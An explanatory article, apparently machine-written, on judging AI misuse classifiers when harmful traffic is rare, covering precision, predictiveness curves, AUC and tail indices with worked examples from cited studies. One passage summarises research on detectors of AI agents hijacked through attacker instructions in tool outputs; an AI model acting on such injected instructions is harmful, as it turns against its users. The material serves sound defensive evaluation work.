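# Evaluating AI Misuse Classifiers When Harm Is Rare: Predictiveness Curves, the Partial U and Other Tail Summaries

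## What a misuse screen does and why rare harm makes it hard to judge

A misuse screen is a classifier that scores requests to an AI system, or the system's answers, for harmfulness and flags those above a threshold. Developers run such screens alongside language models to catch, for example, attempts at fraud or requests for help with a biological weapon. Screens are hard to judge because almost all traffic is harmless. Even if a screen does very well on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, almost all of the cases it flags in use can be false alarms.

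### From a request to an action

Any number that tends to rise with harmfulness can serve as a score. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, describe HERALD, a screen that reads a language model's internal activations while the model processes a prompt. At each layer, HERALD measures how closely the activation lines up with a direction that separates harmful from harmless training prompts. It condenses these measurements into seven features and feeds them to a very small neural network, which returns a score between 0 and 1. HERALD classifies a prompt as harmful if it scores 0.5 or more.

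Other screens are language models trained to reply with a verdict. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guardrail for a local linguistic context, points out that these give a yes or no without a score. Without a score, there is no threshold to adjust. The study uses the probability that the model assigns to the first token of its verdict as the score.

The risk of a case is the probability that it is harmful given its score. The score need not equal the risk, which depends on how common harm is in the traffic. For example, a prompt that HERALD scores at 0.5 may have a risk far below 0.5.

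When a score crosses the threshold, the operator may block the exchange, escalate it to a more careful check, or log it for a person to review later. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed real-time classifier guards and offline monitoring as separate parts of its safeguards plan in 2025. The operator can set a different threshold for each action, since wrongly cutting off a user does more damage than wrongly adding a transcript to a review queue. Every action applies to the flagged tail, the highest-scoring fraction of traffic, which can be very small. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a 2026 example in which Anthropic had one of its models search about 133 million past exchanges for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, roughly nine per million exchanges. All but 62 came from Anthropic's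 own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

### Five rates and a curve

Suppose that a million exchanges pass through a screen and that 100 of them are harmful. That rate, 0.01%, is a plausible order of magnitude. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated from real traffic that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts. These are signs of distress, not misuse, and OpenAI warns that such rare events are difficult to measure. Suppose also that the screen catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

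| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Five rates follow from these counts:

- Prevalence (ρ) is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the screen flags: 90 in 100, or 90%.
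- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the screen flags: 9,999 in 999,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful: 90 in 10,089, or about 0.9%.
- The flag rate (f) is the share of all traffic that the screen flags, rightly or wrongly: 10,089 in 1,000,000, or about 1%.

Recall and FPR are each calculated from one column of the table, so doubling the number of harmful exchanges would change neither. Precision uses both columns, so it changes with prevalence. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless here because the screen in the table is 99.0% accurate, while a screen that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also warns that when harmless records dominate, correct negatives can keep accuracy high despite substantial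 missed risk.

All of these numbers are calculated at a single threshold. If the operator lowers it, the screen flags more harmful and harmless cases, so recall and FPR both rise. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a score that ranks every harmful case above every harmless one.

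### The base-rate calculation

Precision at any prevalence follows from recall and FPR:

precision = ρ × recall / (ρ × recall + (1 − ρ) × FPR)

The numerator is the share of traffic that the screen flags rightly. The denominator is the flag rate.

HERALD shows how low precision can be when ρ is small. Mohammad and Bayazıt ran it on seven benchmarks of benign prompts and report the true negative rate, which is the share of harmless prompts left unflagged, or 1 minus the FPR. With an underlying Llama model of 8 billion parameters, the average was 98.8%, for an FPR of 1.2%. At that rate, HERALD would wrongly flag about 12,000 of 999,900 harmless exchanges. Even if it caught all 100 harmful exchanges, its precision would be 100 in 12,100, or about 0.8%, and it would be lower still if HERALD missed any.

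The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. Across the four models on which Mohammad and Bayazıt built HERALD, the average true negative rate ranged only from 98.6% to 98.9%. But HERALD flagged nothing on a coding benchmark and a school-mathematics benchmark, while on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, its true negative rate was between 93.9% and 97.1%. If an assistant's traffic looks more like Alpaca than like school mathematics, which seems likely for a general chatbot, the FPR is 2.9% to 6.1% and the best possible precision at this prevalence falls to between 0.16% and 0.34%. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open-weight screen whose smaller version has a similar FPR of 4.3% on public benchmarks, which would mean about 43,000 false flags in the same million exchanges.

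Precision depends as much on prevalence as on the quality of the screen. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1.2%, precision is 88% when 8% of traffic is harmful, 46% at 1%, 7.7% at 0.1% and 0.8% at 0.01%. An evaluator who reports precision therefore has to state the assumed prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's unethical behaviour, assumes a prevalence of 8%, which is 800 times the prevalence in the table, and describes the figure as only a proxy.

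Dividing the true flags by the false ones shows that the odds that a flag is right equal the odds of harm in the traffic multiplied by recall/FPR. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a screen needs a ratio of about 10,000 before half its flags are right, which at 90% recall means an FPR of 0.009%. Better recall helps very little. In the table, raising it from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, whereas cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% would lift it to 8%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found that the false alarm rate was also the limiting factor for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins.

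A screen with a precision of 0.8% can still be useful, because the cases it flags are about 80 times as likely to be harmful as a random exchange. Its 12,000 false flags per million exchanges may be tolerable if the next step is a cheap automated check, but they are a serious defect if the next step is to block the user. OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall.

Precision depends on the mix of harmless traffic as well as on prevalence, so a stated precision means little without both. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested classifiers for detecting AI agents that have received an attacker's instructions through their tools. One, a logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.879. With 2% of sessions under attack, its precision at the threshold fixed in training was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every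 true one. With 0.1% under attack, the formula gives a precision of 0.4%. Abbasi and colleagues then held prevalence at 2% and changed only the harmless sessions. Precision was 11.7% when all of them were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard negatives, which are harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones.

### An audit of a commercial screen

An operator can estimate precision by having people check a sample of flagged cases. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on what the screen missed. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), a study of moderation on a social network, notes that estimating it requires a random sample of the whole content stream. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 exchanges would contain one harmful case on average. Evaluators therefore usually work with case-control data, sampling harmful and harmless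 cases separately until they have enough of each. The ratio of harmful to harmless cases in such data does not reflect prevalence, so evaluators can measure recall and FPR directly but need a separate estimate of prevalence to calculate precision.

An audit from October 2026, published in *SITO*, has this structure. Tuzhykov (2026) tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users, on six kinds of harm: payment fraud, recruitment of money mules, social engineering, romance scams, gambling harm and bullying. The test set contained 2,332 synthetic messages and conversations, 1,179 harmful and 1,153 harmless, in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. Most of the harmless ones were hard negatives, such as a bank's genuine warning or a scam message with every harmful element edited out. The service returns a risk score and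 a recommended action, and Tuzhykov counted a case as flagged when the service recommended acting.

On the English cases, recall ran from 84.9% to 94.1% across the six categories and the FPR from 0% to 4.3%. In social engineering, the category with the highest FPR, 95.7% of flags were correct, but about half of the test cases were harmful. At a prevalence of 1%, the same recall and FPR for social engineering imply roughly 9 true flags and 43 false ones per thousand messages, and 18% of flags would be correct. Of the three categories with any false positives, money-mule recruitment would have the highest share of correct flags at this prevalence, 36%. At the table's prevalence of 1 in 10,000, about 0.2% of social engineering flags would be correct.

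In the other three categories the service flagged no harmless English cases, but each category had only 115 to 118 of them, too few to rule out an FPR of 3.2%. At that rate and 1% prevalence, only about one flag in five would be correct. A test set of this size therefore cannot show whether most of the cases in a moderator's queue would be harmful.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic. Across all languages, the false positives all came from the two hardest kinds of harmless text, and the service flagged none of the 358 educational messages, accounts of past incidents and unrelated everyday messages. The recall figures may be too optimistic. Two families of language models wrote nearly all the cases, and recall was only 67.9% on the 28 harmful cases in a small control set from a third family. Recall also varied by speaker. It was 95.1% for messages from perpetrators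 but 63.6% for third-party reports of harm in progress, which Tuzhykov sent without the settings that the service offers for such reports. ImproveIT Solutions, a company that Tuteliq had engaged for the purpose, commissioned and funded the audit. Tuteliq provided access to its service and could correct factual errors, but had no editorial control.

### One threshold or all of them

In the gambling category of Tuzhykov's audit, the risk score separated harmful from harmless English cases perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, yet the service failed to act on 14.4% of the harmful ones. The rule that turned scores into actions used the wrong threshold. AUC could not show this because it does not depend on any particular threshold.

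Abbasi and colleagues found a similar gap with AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that has a language model judge whether an agent's actions still serve its user. They ran it on two different models over the same recorded sessions and got nearly identical AUCs, 0.930 and 0.934. Under the published decision rule, the two versions caught similar shares of the hijacked sessions, 90.0% and 88.3%, but one wrongly flagged 17.3% of the benign sessions and the other 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, their precisions would be 9.6% and 32%. An operator who saw only the AUCs would miss this difference. Some of the gap may come from where the rule happens to fall on each model's curve, and a stricter threshold might fix the worse version.

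This problem is worst when harm is rare, because the operator can use only the far left end of the ROC curve. An operator who can review 1,000 of every million exchanges needs an FPR of about 0.1% or less. That range covers a thousandth of the curve's width, so it can add at most 0.001 to the AUC. A screen could miss every harmful exchange in that range and still have an AUC of 0.999.

It seems natural, then, to summarise only the scores on which the operator acts. Biostatisticians have a suitable tool in the predictiveness curve, which plots risk against the share of the population with equal or lower risk. Analysts can use the curve to compute an index for the riskiest tenth or hundredth alone. However, AUC uses every case in the test set and needs neither a prevalence nor a choice of cut-off, while a tail index may depend on a handful of cases and can change with the range the analyst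 picks. Whether a tail index should replace AUC in judging a misuse screen, or only be reported alongside it, depends on what the index measures within the tail and how precisely it can be estimated from the available data.

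## Building a predictiveness curve from harmful and harmless samples

To draw a predictiveness curve, an analyst needs the risk at each score and the share of traffic that receives that score. Both depend on prevalence, so an analyst with case-control data needs a prevalence estimate from another source.

### Origins in medicine

Bura and Gastwirth published the plot in 2001 as the binary regression quantile plot, which shows how much a predictor matters when the outcome is yes or no. Huang, Pepe and Feng (2007) proposed it as the predictiveness curve in *Evaluating the predictiveness of a continuous marker*. They argued that a medical marker's predictive capacity is related to how risk, given the marker, varies across a population. The curve can also compare markers with different units. This is useful for misuse screens such as HERALD's score and the first-token probability in the TWGuard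 study, which have no common unit, because risk and share of traffic mean the same thing for both.

In *Integrating the Predictiveness of a Marker with Its Performance as a Classifier*, Pepe, Feng and colleagues (2008) drew the curve for 5,519 men in a prostate cancer trial, 4.7% of whom had high-grade disease. They calculated each man's risk from a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), his age, a physical examination and any earlier biopsy, then plotted the risks from lowest to highest. At 90% on the horizontal axis the curve stood at 10.4%, so a tenth of the men had at least that risk. A model with no information would give every man a risk of 4.7%, and its curve would be flat. For illustration, Pepe and colleagues supposed that doctors would recommend a biopsy at a risk of 20% or more and advise against one below 2%. The high range contained 2.2% of the men and the low range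 39.0%, which left 58.8% without a clear recommendation.

These men came from a single cohort, so the prevalence could be estimated from the same data. *Semiparametric and nonparametric methods for evaluating risk prediction markers in case-control studies* (Huang and Pepe, 2008) extended the method to studies that sample cases and controls separately, as most early studies of markers do. *A multi-locus predictiveness curve and its summary assessment for genetic risk prediction* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025; manuscript of an earlier journal article) extended it to predictors with no natural order, such as combinations of genetic variants. This version works with groups of subjects and requires no assumption about how risk changes from one group to the next, so it is the simplest to apply to a misuse screen.

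### From two samples to a curve

The groups, written g_1, g_2 and so on, can be ranges of a screen's score. They can also be patterns of yes-or-no verdicts from several classifiers, which have no natural order either. With D standing for "harmful", the steps are:

1. In the harmful sample, count the share of cases that fall in each group, P(g_i|D). Do the same in the harmless sample to get P(g_i|not D).
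2. Take the prevalence ρ from another source, such as a labelled random sample of traffic.
3. Calculate the share of all traffic in each group: p_i = P(g_i|D)ρ + P(g_i|not D)(1 − ρ).
4. Calculate the risk in each group: r_i = P(g_i|D)ρ / [P(g_i|D)ρ + P(g_i|not D)(1 − ρ)].
5. Sort the groups from lowest to highest risk and add up their shares of traffic, so that q_i = p_1 + … + p_i.
6. Plot risk against cumulative share. Each group becomes a step with width p_i and height r_i.

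The formula for r_i is the base-rate calculation for precision, applied to one group instead of to everything above a threshold. Huang and Pepe use an equivalent form that starts from the odds of harm in the test set:

odds in traffic = odds in the test set × (number harmless / number harmful) × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The middle factor removes the ratio that the evaluator chose when collecting the samples, and the last factor puts in the real one. (A later formula in Huang and Pepe's working paper prints the last factor upside down. The form given here is the one that follows from Bayes' theorem.)

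### A screen with five score bins

Suppose an evaluator has 200 harmful and 2,000 harmless exchanges, sorts them into five bins by score, and puts prevalence at 1 in 10,000.

| Bin | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Share of traffic | Cumulative share | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest scores) | 4 | 1,400 | 69.99% | 69.99% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 6 | 400 | 20.00% | 89.99% | 0.0015% |
| 3 | 20 | 160 | 8.00% | 97.99% | 0.012% |
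| 4 | 50 | 38 | 1.90% | 99.89% | 0.13% |
| 5 (highest scores) | 120 | 2 | 0.11% | 100% | 5.7% |

In the test set, 120 of the 122 exchanges in the top bin (98%) are harmful, but in traffic only 5.7% would be. Multiplying the test-set odds of 60 to 1 by 10 for the sampling ratio and by 1/9,999 for prevalence gives odds of about 0.06 in traffic. Out of a million exchanges, the top bin would receive about 1,060, including 60 harmful ones, and the bottom bin about 700,000, including 2 harmful ones.

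This curve is hard to read on ordinary axes because it stays close to zero for almost its whole length and jumps within the last thousandth of its width. The curves in the medical examples are much easier to read because their outcomes are much more common. For a misuse screen, it helps to plot risk against the share of traffic with higher risk, using logarithmic scales for both, so that the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% are evenly spaced.

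### Reading recall, precision and FPR off the curve

Pepe and colleagues showed that the usual rates can be calculated from areas in the plot. The total area under the curve equals ρ, because the average risk in a population is its prevalence. If the operator flags everything to the right of some point, the area under that part of the curve is the share of all traffic that is both flagged and harmful. Dividing this area by ρ gives recall, and dividing it by the flag rate f gives precision. The area between that part of the curve and the line at risk 1 is the share of all traffic that is flagged but harmless, and dividing it by 1 − ρ gives the FPR.

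When the operator flags only the top bin, the strip is 0.106% wide and the area under the curve within it is 0.006%. Recall is 0.006/0.01, or 60%, precision is 5.7% and the FPR is 0.1%. Adding the fourth bin widens the strip to 2.0% of traffic, which raises recall to 85% but lowers precision to 0.42% and raises the FPR to 2.0%. The fourth bin's risk, 0.13%, is the precision of the extra flags alone, so the curve shows the effect of lowering the threshold more clearly than overall precision does.

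Gleiss (2025), in *Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency*, describes another way to read these rates, using separate curves for cases with and without the event. Gleiss used age to predict deaths among 578 hospital patients with Covid-19. The curve for patients who died crossed a predicted risk of 14.7% at the 19th percentile, so 81% of them had a higher predicted risk. This layout suits rare harm well. In the five-bin example, the top bin takes up a thousandth of the curve for all traffic but 60% of the curve for harmful exchanges.

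A published recall and FPR also give a predictiveness curve, but one with only two steps. At 90% recall, 1% FPR and 0.01% prevalence, the roughly 99% of traffic that is not flagged has a risk of about 0.001%, and the roughly 1% that is flagged has a risk of about 0.9%. This curve cannot show whether a small part of the flagged traffic has a much higher risk than the rest.

### The ROC and Lorenz curves

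The ROC curve contains everything in the predictiveness curve except prevalence. For each point on the ROC curve, Wei and colleagues derive the matching point on the predictiveness curve:

q = ρ(1 − recall) + (1 − ρ)(1 − FPR)

r = ρs / (ρs + 1 − ρ)

Here s is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. The first equation gives the share of traffic that the screen leaves unflagged, or 1 − f. The second converts the slope into a risk. In the example, recall rises from 0 to 60% as the FPR rises from 0 to 0.1%, a slope of 600, which gives the 5.7% risk. The slope is 13 across the fourth bin and 0.03 across the bottom bin.

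If a developer publishes a full ROC curve, an operator can build the predictiveness curve for any prevalence. Huang and Pepe (2007), in *A Parametric ROC Model Based Approach for Evaluating the Predictiveness of Continuous Markers*, first fit a smooth mathematical form to the ROC curve, then use it to estimate all or part of the predictiveness curve. This is difficult for a misuse screen because the flagged tail depends on the slope at the far left of the ROC curve. A printed plot compresses that part into almost no space, and cases in the middle of the curve may mostly determine the fitted form's shape there.

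Economists devised the Lorenz curve to show how unequally income is distributed. Applied to risk, it plots the share of all harm found in the lowest-risk fraction q of traffic. This share is the area under the predictiveness curve from 0 to q, divided by ρ. In the example, the safest 90% of traffic contains 5% of the harm, the safest 98% contains 15% and the safest 99.9% contains 40%. A screen that flags the rest of the traffic therefore has a recall of 95%, 85% or 60%, respectively.

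When harm is rare, the Lorenz curve adds almost nothing to the ROC curve. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the share of traffic left unflagged is nearly equal to 1 − FPR, and the Lorenz curve is nearly the ROC curve turned upside down. The formulas of Wei and colleagues give the area under the Lorenz curve as (1 − ρ)(1 − AUC) + ρ/2, which is close to 1 − AUC when ρ is small. In the example, connecting the points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.972 and a Lorenz area of 0.028, which add up to 1 to three decimal places.

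Pepe and colleagues object to both curves because neither displays absolute risk. On the ROC curves of three prostate cancer models, they marked the point where risk reached 20%, and the points differed in both recall and FPR. The ROC curves alone don't show where these points are. Similarly, an operator who wants to act on any exchange with at least a 1% chance of being harmful can't find that threshold from an ROC curve alone.

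### When the prevalence is wrong

The prevalence ρ comes from outside the test set, so an error in ρ causes an error in the curve. The next table uses the same samples and changes only ρ.

| | ρ = 1 in 100,000 | ρ = 1 in 10,000 | ρ = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic in top bin | 0.101% | 0.106% | 0.160% |
| Risk in top bin | 0.60% | 5.7% | 37.5% |
| Risk in fourth bin | 0.013% | 0.13% | 1.3% |

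Changing ρ doesn't affect the order of the bins or the recall and FPR at each threshold. It barely changes the widths, because harmless exchanges make up most of every bin. The heights change almost in proportion to ρ while risk is low, and proportionally less as risk approaches 1.

A rule based on a risk threshold can therefore flag very different amounts of traffic depending on the prevalence. A rule that flags bins with a risk of at least 1% flags no traffic at the lowest prevalence in the table, 0.11% at the middle one and 2.1% at the highest. Flagging a fixed fraction of traffic avoids this variation, but the operator still does not know how many of the flags will be right.

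Huang and Pepe found a milder version of this effect when they compared PSA with PSA velocity, the rate at which a man's PSA changes. They varied the prevalence of prostate cancer by 25% either way, from 16.5% to 27.4%. PSA had the steeper curve throughout. At the lower prevalence, it put 12.5% of men above a risk of 30%, compared with 2.9% for PSA velocity. At the higher prevalence, the figures were 38.9% and 36.9%, and the difference was no longer significant. An estimate of the prevalence of misuse could easily be wrong by much more than 25%, so an evaluator should draw the curve for several values of ρ. Comparisons between screens at a fixed risk need the most care, because even their outcome can depend on ρ.

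### When risk does not rise with the score

Step 5 sorts the groups by risk, so the curve can never fall. But if the evaluator uses the same data to estimate the risks and sort the groups, some of the rise may come from chance. Wei and colleagues therefore take the order of the groups from the training data and estimate the risks again on new data, so their curve can fall as well as rise.

They tried this with models of nicotine dependence, built on a sample of 1,170 people and tested on another of 1,404. A model with three predictors had similar curves in both samples. With five predictors, the curve on the new sample still rose, though irregularly, and with seven it had hardly any upward trend. The larger models had overfitted the training sample. A misuse classifier could fail in the same way, or its curve could fall because a new kind of harmless request gets very high scores.

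Isotonic regression is the standard way to remove such dips. It finds the best-fitting set of risks that never decreases as the score increases. Huang and Pepe describe the procedure for individual cases, with no bins fixed in advance. The analyst sorts all cases by score and merges any two neighbouring blocks if the higher-scoring one has a smaller share of harmful cases. The merged block takes their combined share, and the analyst keeps merging until the share never falls as the score rises. The odds formula then converts each block's share into a risk in traffic. The area under the resulting curve always equals the assumed ρ.

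Merging improves the estimates when the dips are noise. In one simulation, Wei and colleagues drew 1,000 case-control data sets from a population with a prevalence of 1.6%. For the weakest of their four disease models, the average estimate of R-squared, an index of how widely risks spread around the prevalence, was about three times the true value because random ups and downs in the estimated risks looked like real differences. After isotonic regression, the average estimate was only 35% too high.

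But a dip in the flagged tail may be real. Suppose a new test set has the same bottom three bins as before, but the fourth bin holds 120 harmful and 20 harmless exchanges and the top bin holds 50 harmful and 20 harmless. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the risk is 0.60% in the fourth bin and 0.25% in the top one. Isotonic regression merges them into one block at 0.42%. If the operator flags only the top bin, the smoothed curve implies a recall of 42%, but the actual recall is 25%. Wei and colleagues warn that smoothing loses information, and here it would hide a serious defect in the bin the operator flags. The evaluator should look at the unsmoothed curve first.

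Another weakness of isotonic regression is that it can overstate risk at the highest scores. Suppose that, in the original example, 70 of the 120 harmful exchanges in the top bin score higher than both of the harmless ones. Isotonic regression puts those 70 in a block of their own and assigns it a risk of 100% at any prevalence, because correcting for prevalence cannot reduce infinite odds. If 1 in 10,000 harmless exchanges in real traffic reached those scores, the true risk would be 26%, but a sample of 2,000 harmless exchanges would probably contain none of them. Even the 5.7% estimate for the whole top bin depends on only two harmless exchanges.

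Huang and Pepe's alternative is to fit a smooth model, such as a logistic regression of harm on the score. The case-control design distorts only the model's intercept, which the analyst corrects by adding log[(number harmless / number harmful) × ρ / (1 − ρ)]. In the example, this lowers the intercept by 6.9. The smooth model uses the data more efficiently than isotonic regression. In a sample of 250 men with prostate cancer and 250 without, the smooth model's estimate of the share of men with a PSA-based risk above 30% was 24.4%, with a 95% interval from 19.1% to 29.6%. Isotonic regression gave 30.2%, with an interval from 14.0% to 44.7%.

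That precision depends on the model having the right shape. Huang and Pepe suggest flexible curves to reduce the danger of getting the shape wrong, but their simulations used a prevalence of 20%. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the few harmless cases with high scores have little influence on a logistic regression, so the risks it estimates in the flagged tail may be largely extrapolation.

### Why calibration matters

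Plotting the classifier's own output, which often looks like a probability, can replace the two samples only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the observed frequencies. If the evaluator trained the classifier on the test set's mixture, with one harmful exchange for every ten harmless ones, it might well give the top bin a score of about 0.98, which would be 17 times too high as a risk. A classifier that gives every exchange either 0 or 1 would produce a curve that looks perfect, even if its answers were random.

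Miscalibration does not affect how a screen ranks exchanges, so recall and FPR at a given threshold remain correct. *The Residual-based Predictiveness Curve* (Casalicchio, Bischl and colleagues, 2015) treats calibration and the ability to separate cases from controls as two distinct requirements for a prediction model. The predictiveness curve displays both at once, so one screen may have a steeper curve than another simply because it is more overconfident. Gleiss therefore advises using the curve to compare only calibrated models.

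A first check compares the average stated risk with ρ. This can catch a large overall error, but a screen may pass while overstating high risks and understating low ones. For a finer check, Pepe and colleagues divided the men in the prostate cancer trial into tenths by predicted risk and marked the observed share of men with cancer in each tenth on the curve. The marks followed the curve closely, and the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed risk across the tenths, showed no significant misfit. *Assessing risk prediction models in case-control studies using semiparametric and nonparametric methods* (Huang and Pepe, 2010) proposed a version of this test for case-control data.

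Dividing traffic into tenths is much too coarse for a misuse screen. In the five-bin example, the riskiest tenth is almost exactly the top three bins, and its average risk is 0.095%. A screen's predictions could match that average and still be far off for the top bin, where the risk is 5.7%. The groups need to be narrower towards the tail, for example with separate groups for the top 1% and the top 0.1%.

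Even a well-calibrated curve describes only the population its samples represent. The formulas assume that the harmless sample represents harmless traffic, and an evaluator who fills it with hard negatives, as Tuzhykov did for good reasons, breaks that assumption. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary harmless exchanges reached the top bin, instead of the 1 in 1,000 in the test set, the risk there would be 37.5% rather than 5.7%. A tenfold increase in prevalence would have the same effect, and an evaluator could not detect the difference from the test set alone.

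## What AUC, R-squared and the global U reveal about rare harm

An evaluator comparing many screens usually wants one number for each predictiveness curve. Wei and colleagues compare four candidates: R-squared, total gain, average entropy and their own global predictiveness U. The global U is AUC on another scale, and total gain has much the same weakness as AUC when harm is rare. R-squared and average entropy do reflect the flagged tail, but they are much harder to estimate.

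### Four summaries of one curve

All four indices measure how far a curve departs from the flat line of a screen with no information. In their standardised forms, with r for the risk of an exchange and all averages taken over the whole of traffic, they are:

- R-squared: the average of (r − ρ)², divided by ρ(1 − ρ).
- Total gain: the average of |r − ρ|, divided by 2ρ(1 − ρ). Bura and Gastwirth proposed it to summarise their original plot.
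- Average entropy: the share of the uncertainty about whether an exchange is harmful that the score removes. The uncertainty at risk r is −[r log r + (1 − r) log(1 − r)], which is zero when r is 0 or 1 and greatest when r is 50%.
- Global U: the average difference in risk between two randomly drawn exchanges, subtracting the lower risk from the higher, divided by 2ρ(1 − ρ).

A perfect screen, which gives harmful exchanges a risk of 1 and harmless ones a risk of 0, scores 1 on all four measures. Pepe, Gu and Morris (2010) note in *The Potential of Genes and Other Markers to Inform about Risk* that R-squared has a simpler form, the mean risk of cases minus the mean risk of controls.

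### Why the global U is AUC on another scale

Before standardisation, the global U for a curve made of groups is

U = 2 × the sum of p_i p_j (r_i − r_j) over all pairs with i above j

where p_i is the share of traffic in group i and r_i is its risk. Wei and colleagues prove that this equals 2ρ(1 − ρ)(2AUC − 1). To see why, write a_i for the share of harmful exchanges that fall in group i, and b_i for the share of harmless ones.

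1. The harmful exchanges in group i make up p_i r_i = ρa_i of all traffic, and the whole group makes up p_i = ρa_i + (1 − ρ)b_i.
2. Substituting these into p_i p_j (r_i − r_j) gives ρa_i p_j − ρa_j p_i. The terms that contain a_i a_j cancel, which leaves ρ(1 − ρ)(a_i b_j − a_j b_i).
3. Summed over all pairs, a_i b_j is the chance that a random harmful exchange falls in a higher group than a random harmless one. The sum of a_j b_i is the chance that it falls in a lower group.
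4. AUC is the first chance plus half the chance of a tie, so the first chance minus the second is 2AUC − 1.

Dividing the global U by 2ρ(1 − ρ) gives a standardised U of 2AUC − 1. The five-bin screen in the previous section had an AUC of 0.972, so its standardised U is 0.944 at any prevalence. The unstandardised U changes with ρ, but by the same factor for every screen on the same traffic. The global U therefore ranks screens in the same order as AUC, and reporting both adds no information about the screens.

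This reduction to AUC depends on comparing two risks by subtraction. Wei and colleagues' general formula allows other comparisons, such as one that gives more weight to high risks, and those may not reduce to AUC. Their paper uses only subtraction.

The Lorenz curve doesn't avoid the problem either, because the unstandardised U also equals 2ρ(0.5 − the area under the Lorenz curve). So and Sham (2010), in *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants*, point out that some researchers have treated the area above this curve as the AUC, and the two are nearly equal when harm is rare.

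### Higher AUC, an eighth of the recall

Suppose 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful and the operator can tolerate an FPR of 0.1%. Screen A has 80% recall at that FPR, and its ROC curve then runs in a straight line to the top right corner, where both rates are 100%. Screen B has only 10% recall at the same FPR, but its curve then climbs in a straight line to 100% recall at an FPR of 20%.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
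|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.8995 | 0.9095 |
| Global U (standardised) | 0.799 | 0.819 |
| Total gain (standardised) | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| Average entropy (standardised) | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| R-squared | 0.059 | 0.0013 |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 80% | 10% |
| Precision at 0.1% FPR | 7.4% | 1.0% |

In a million exchanges, each screen wrongly flags about 1,000. Screen A catches 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges and Screen B catches 10, yet B has the higher AUC.

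*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that explains how this happens. Each harmful exchange has an FPR at which the screen's threshold is just low enough to catch it, and AUC is 1 minus the average of these FPRs. The fifth of harmful exchanges that Screen A misses are scattered over the rest of the traffic, so catching them takes an average FPR of about 50%. Screen A's AUC is 0.1005 below a perfect score, and these exchanges account for almost all of that gap. Screen B misses nine-tenths of the harmful exchanges, but catching those takes an average FPR of only about 10%. An operator who cannot go above an FPR of 0.1% will miss a harmful exchange whether catching it takes 10% or 50%.

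Total gain fails for a similar reason. It equals the largest gap between recall and FPR on the ROC curve. For Screen B, that gap occurs at an FPR of 20%, which would give the operator about 200,000 false flags per million exchanges.

Screen B is better than A for some uses. The two ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 16%, and above that B catches more harmful exchanges. If the screen were a first filter that passed a fifth of all traffic to a cheap second check, B would miss none of the harmful exchanges, while A would miss about 16% of them. AUC averages over both uses, but the operator in this example has only one in mind.

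Gaps like this also occur with less contrived models. In *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) simulated predicting self-harm in the 90 days after a mental health visit, using the records of about 3 million patients. In one setting, self-harm followed 0.46% of visits and the models were trained on 50,000 visits. Random forests had an average AUC of 0.813 and logistic regressions 0.809. When each model flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of visits, the random forests caught 14.8% of the events and the regressions 24.8%. The simulation generated outcomes separately for each type of model, so this was not a direct comparison, but it shows that models with nearly equal AUCs can perform very differently in the tail.

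### R-squared reflects the tail but is hard to use

For a screen with a single threshold, subtracting the mean risk of harmless exchanges from that of harmful ones gives

R-squared = (recall − FPR) × (precision − risk among unflagged exchanges)

When harm is rare and the threshold is strict, the two subtracted terms are negligible, so R-squared is close to recall times precision. A screen therefore scores well only if it catches much of the harm with few false flags. For Screen A, the product is 0.80 × 0.074, or 0.059. For Screen B, it is 0.10 × 0.0099, or about 0.001. The table gives 0.0013 for B because it uses the whole curve, which has a further step below the threshold.

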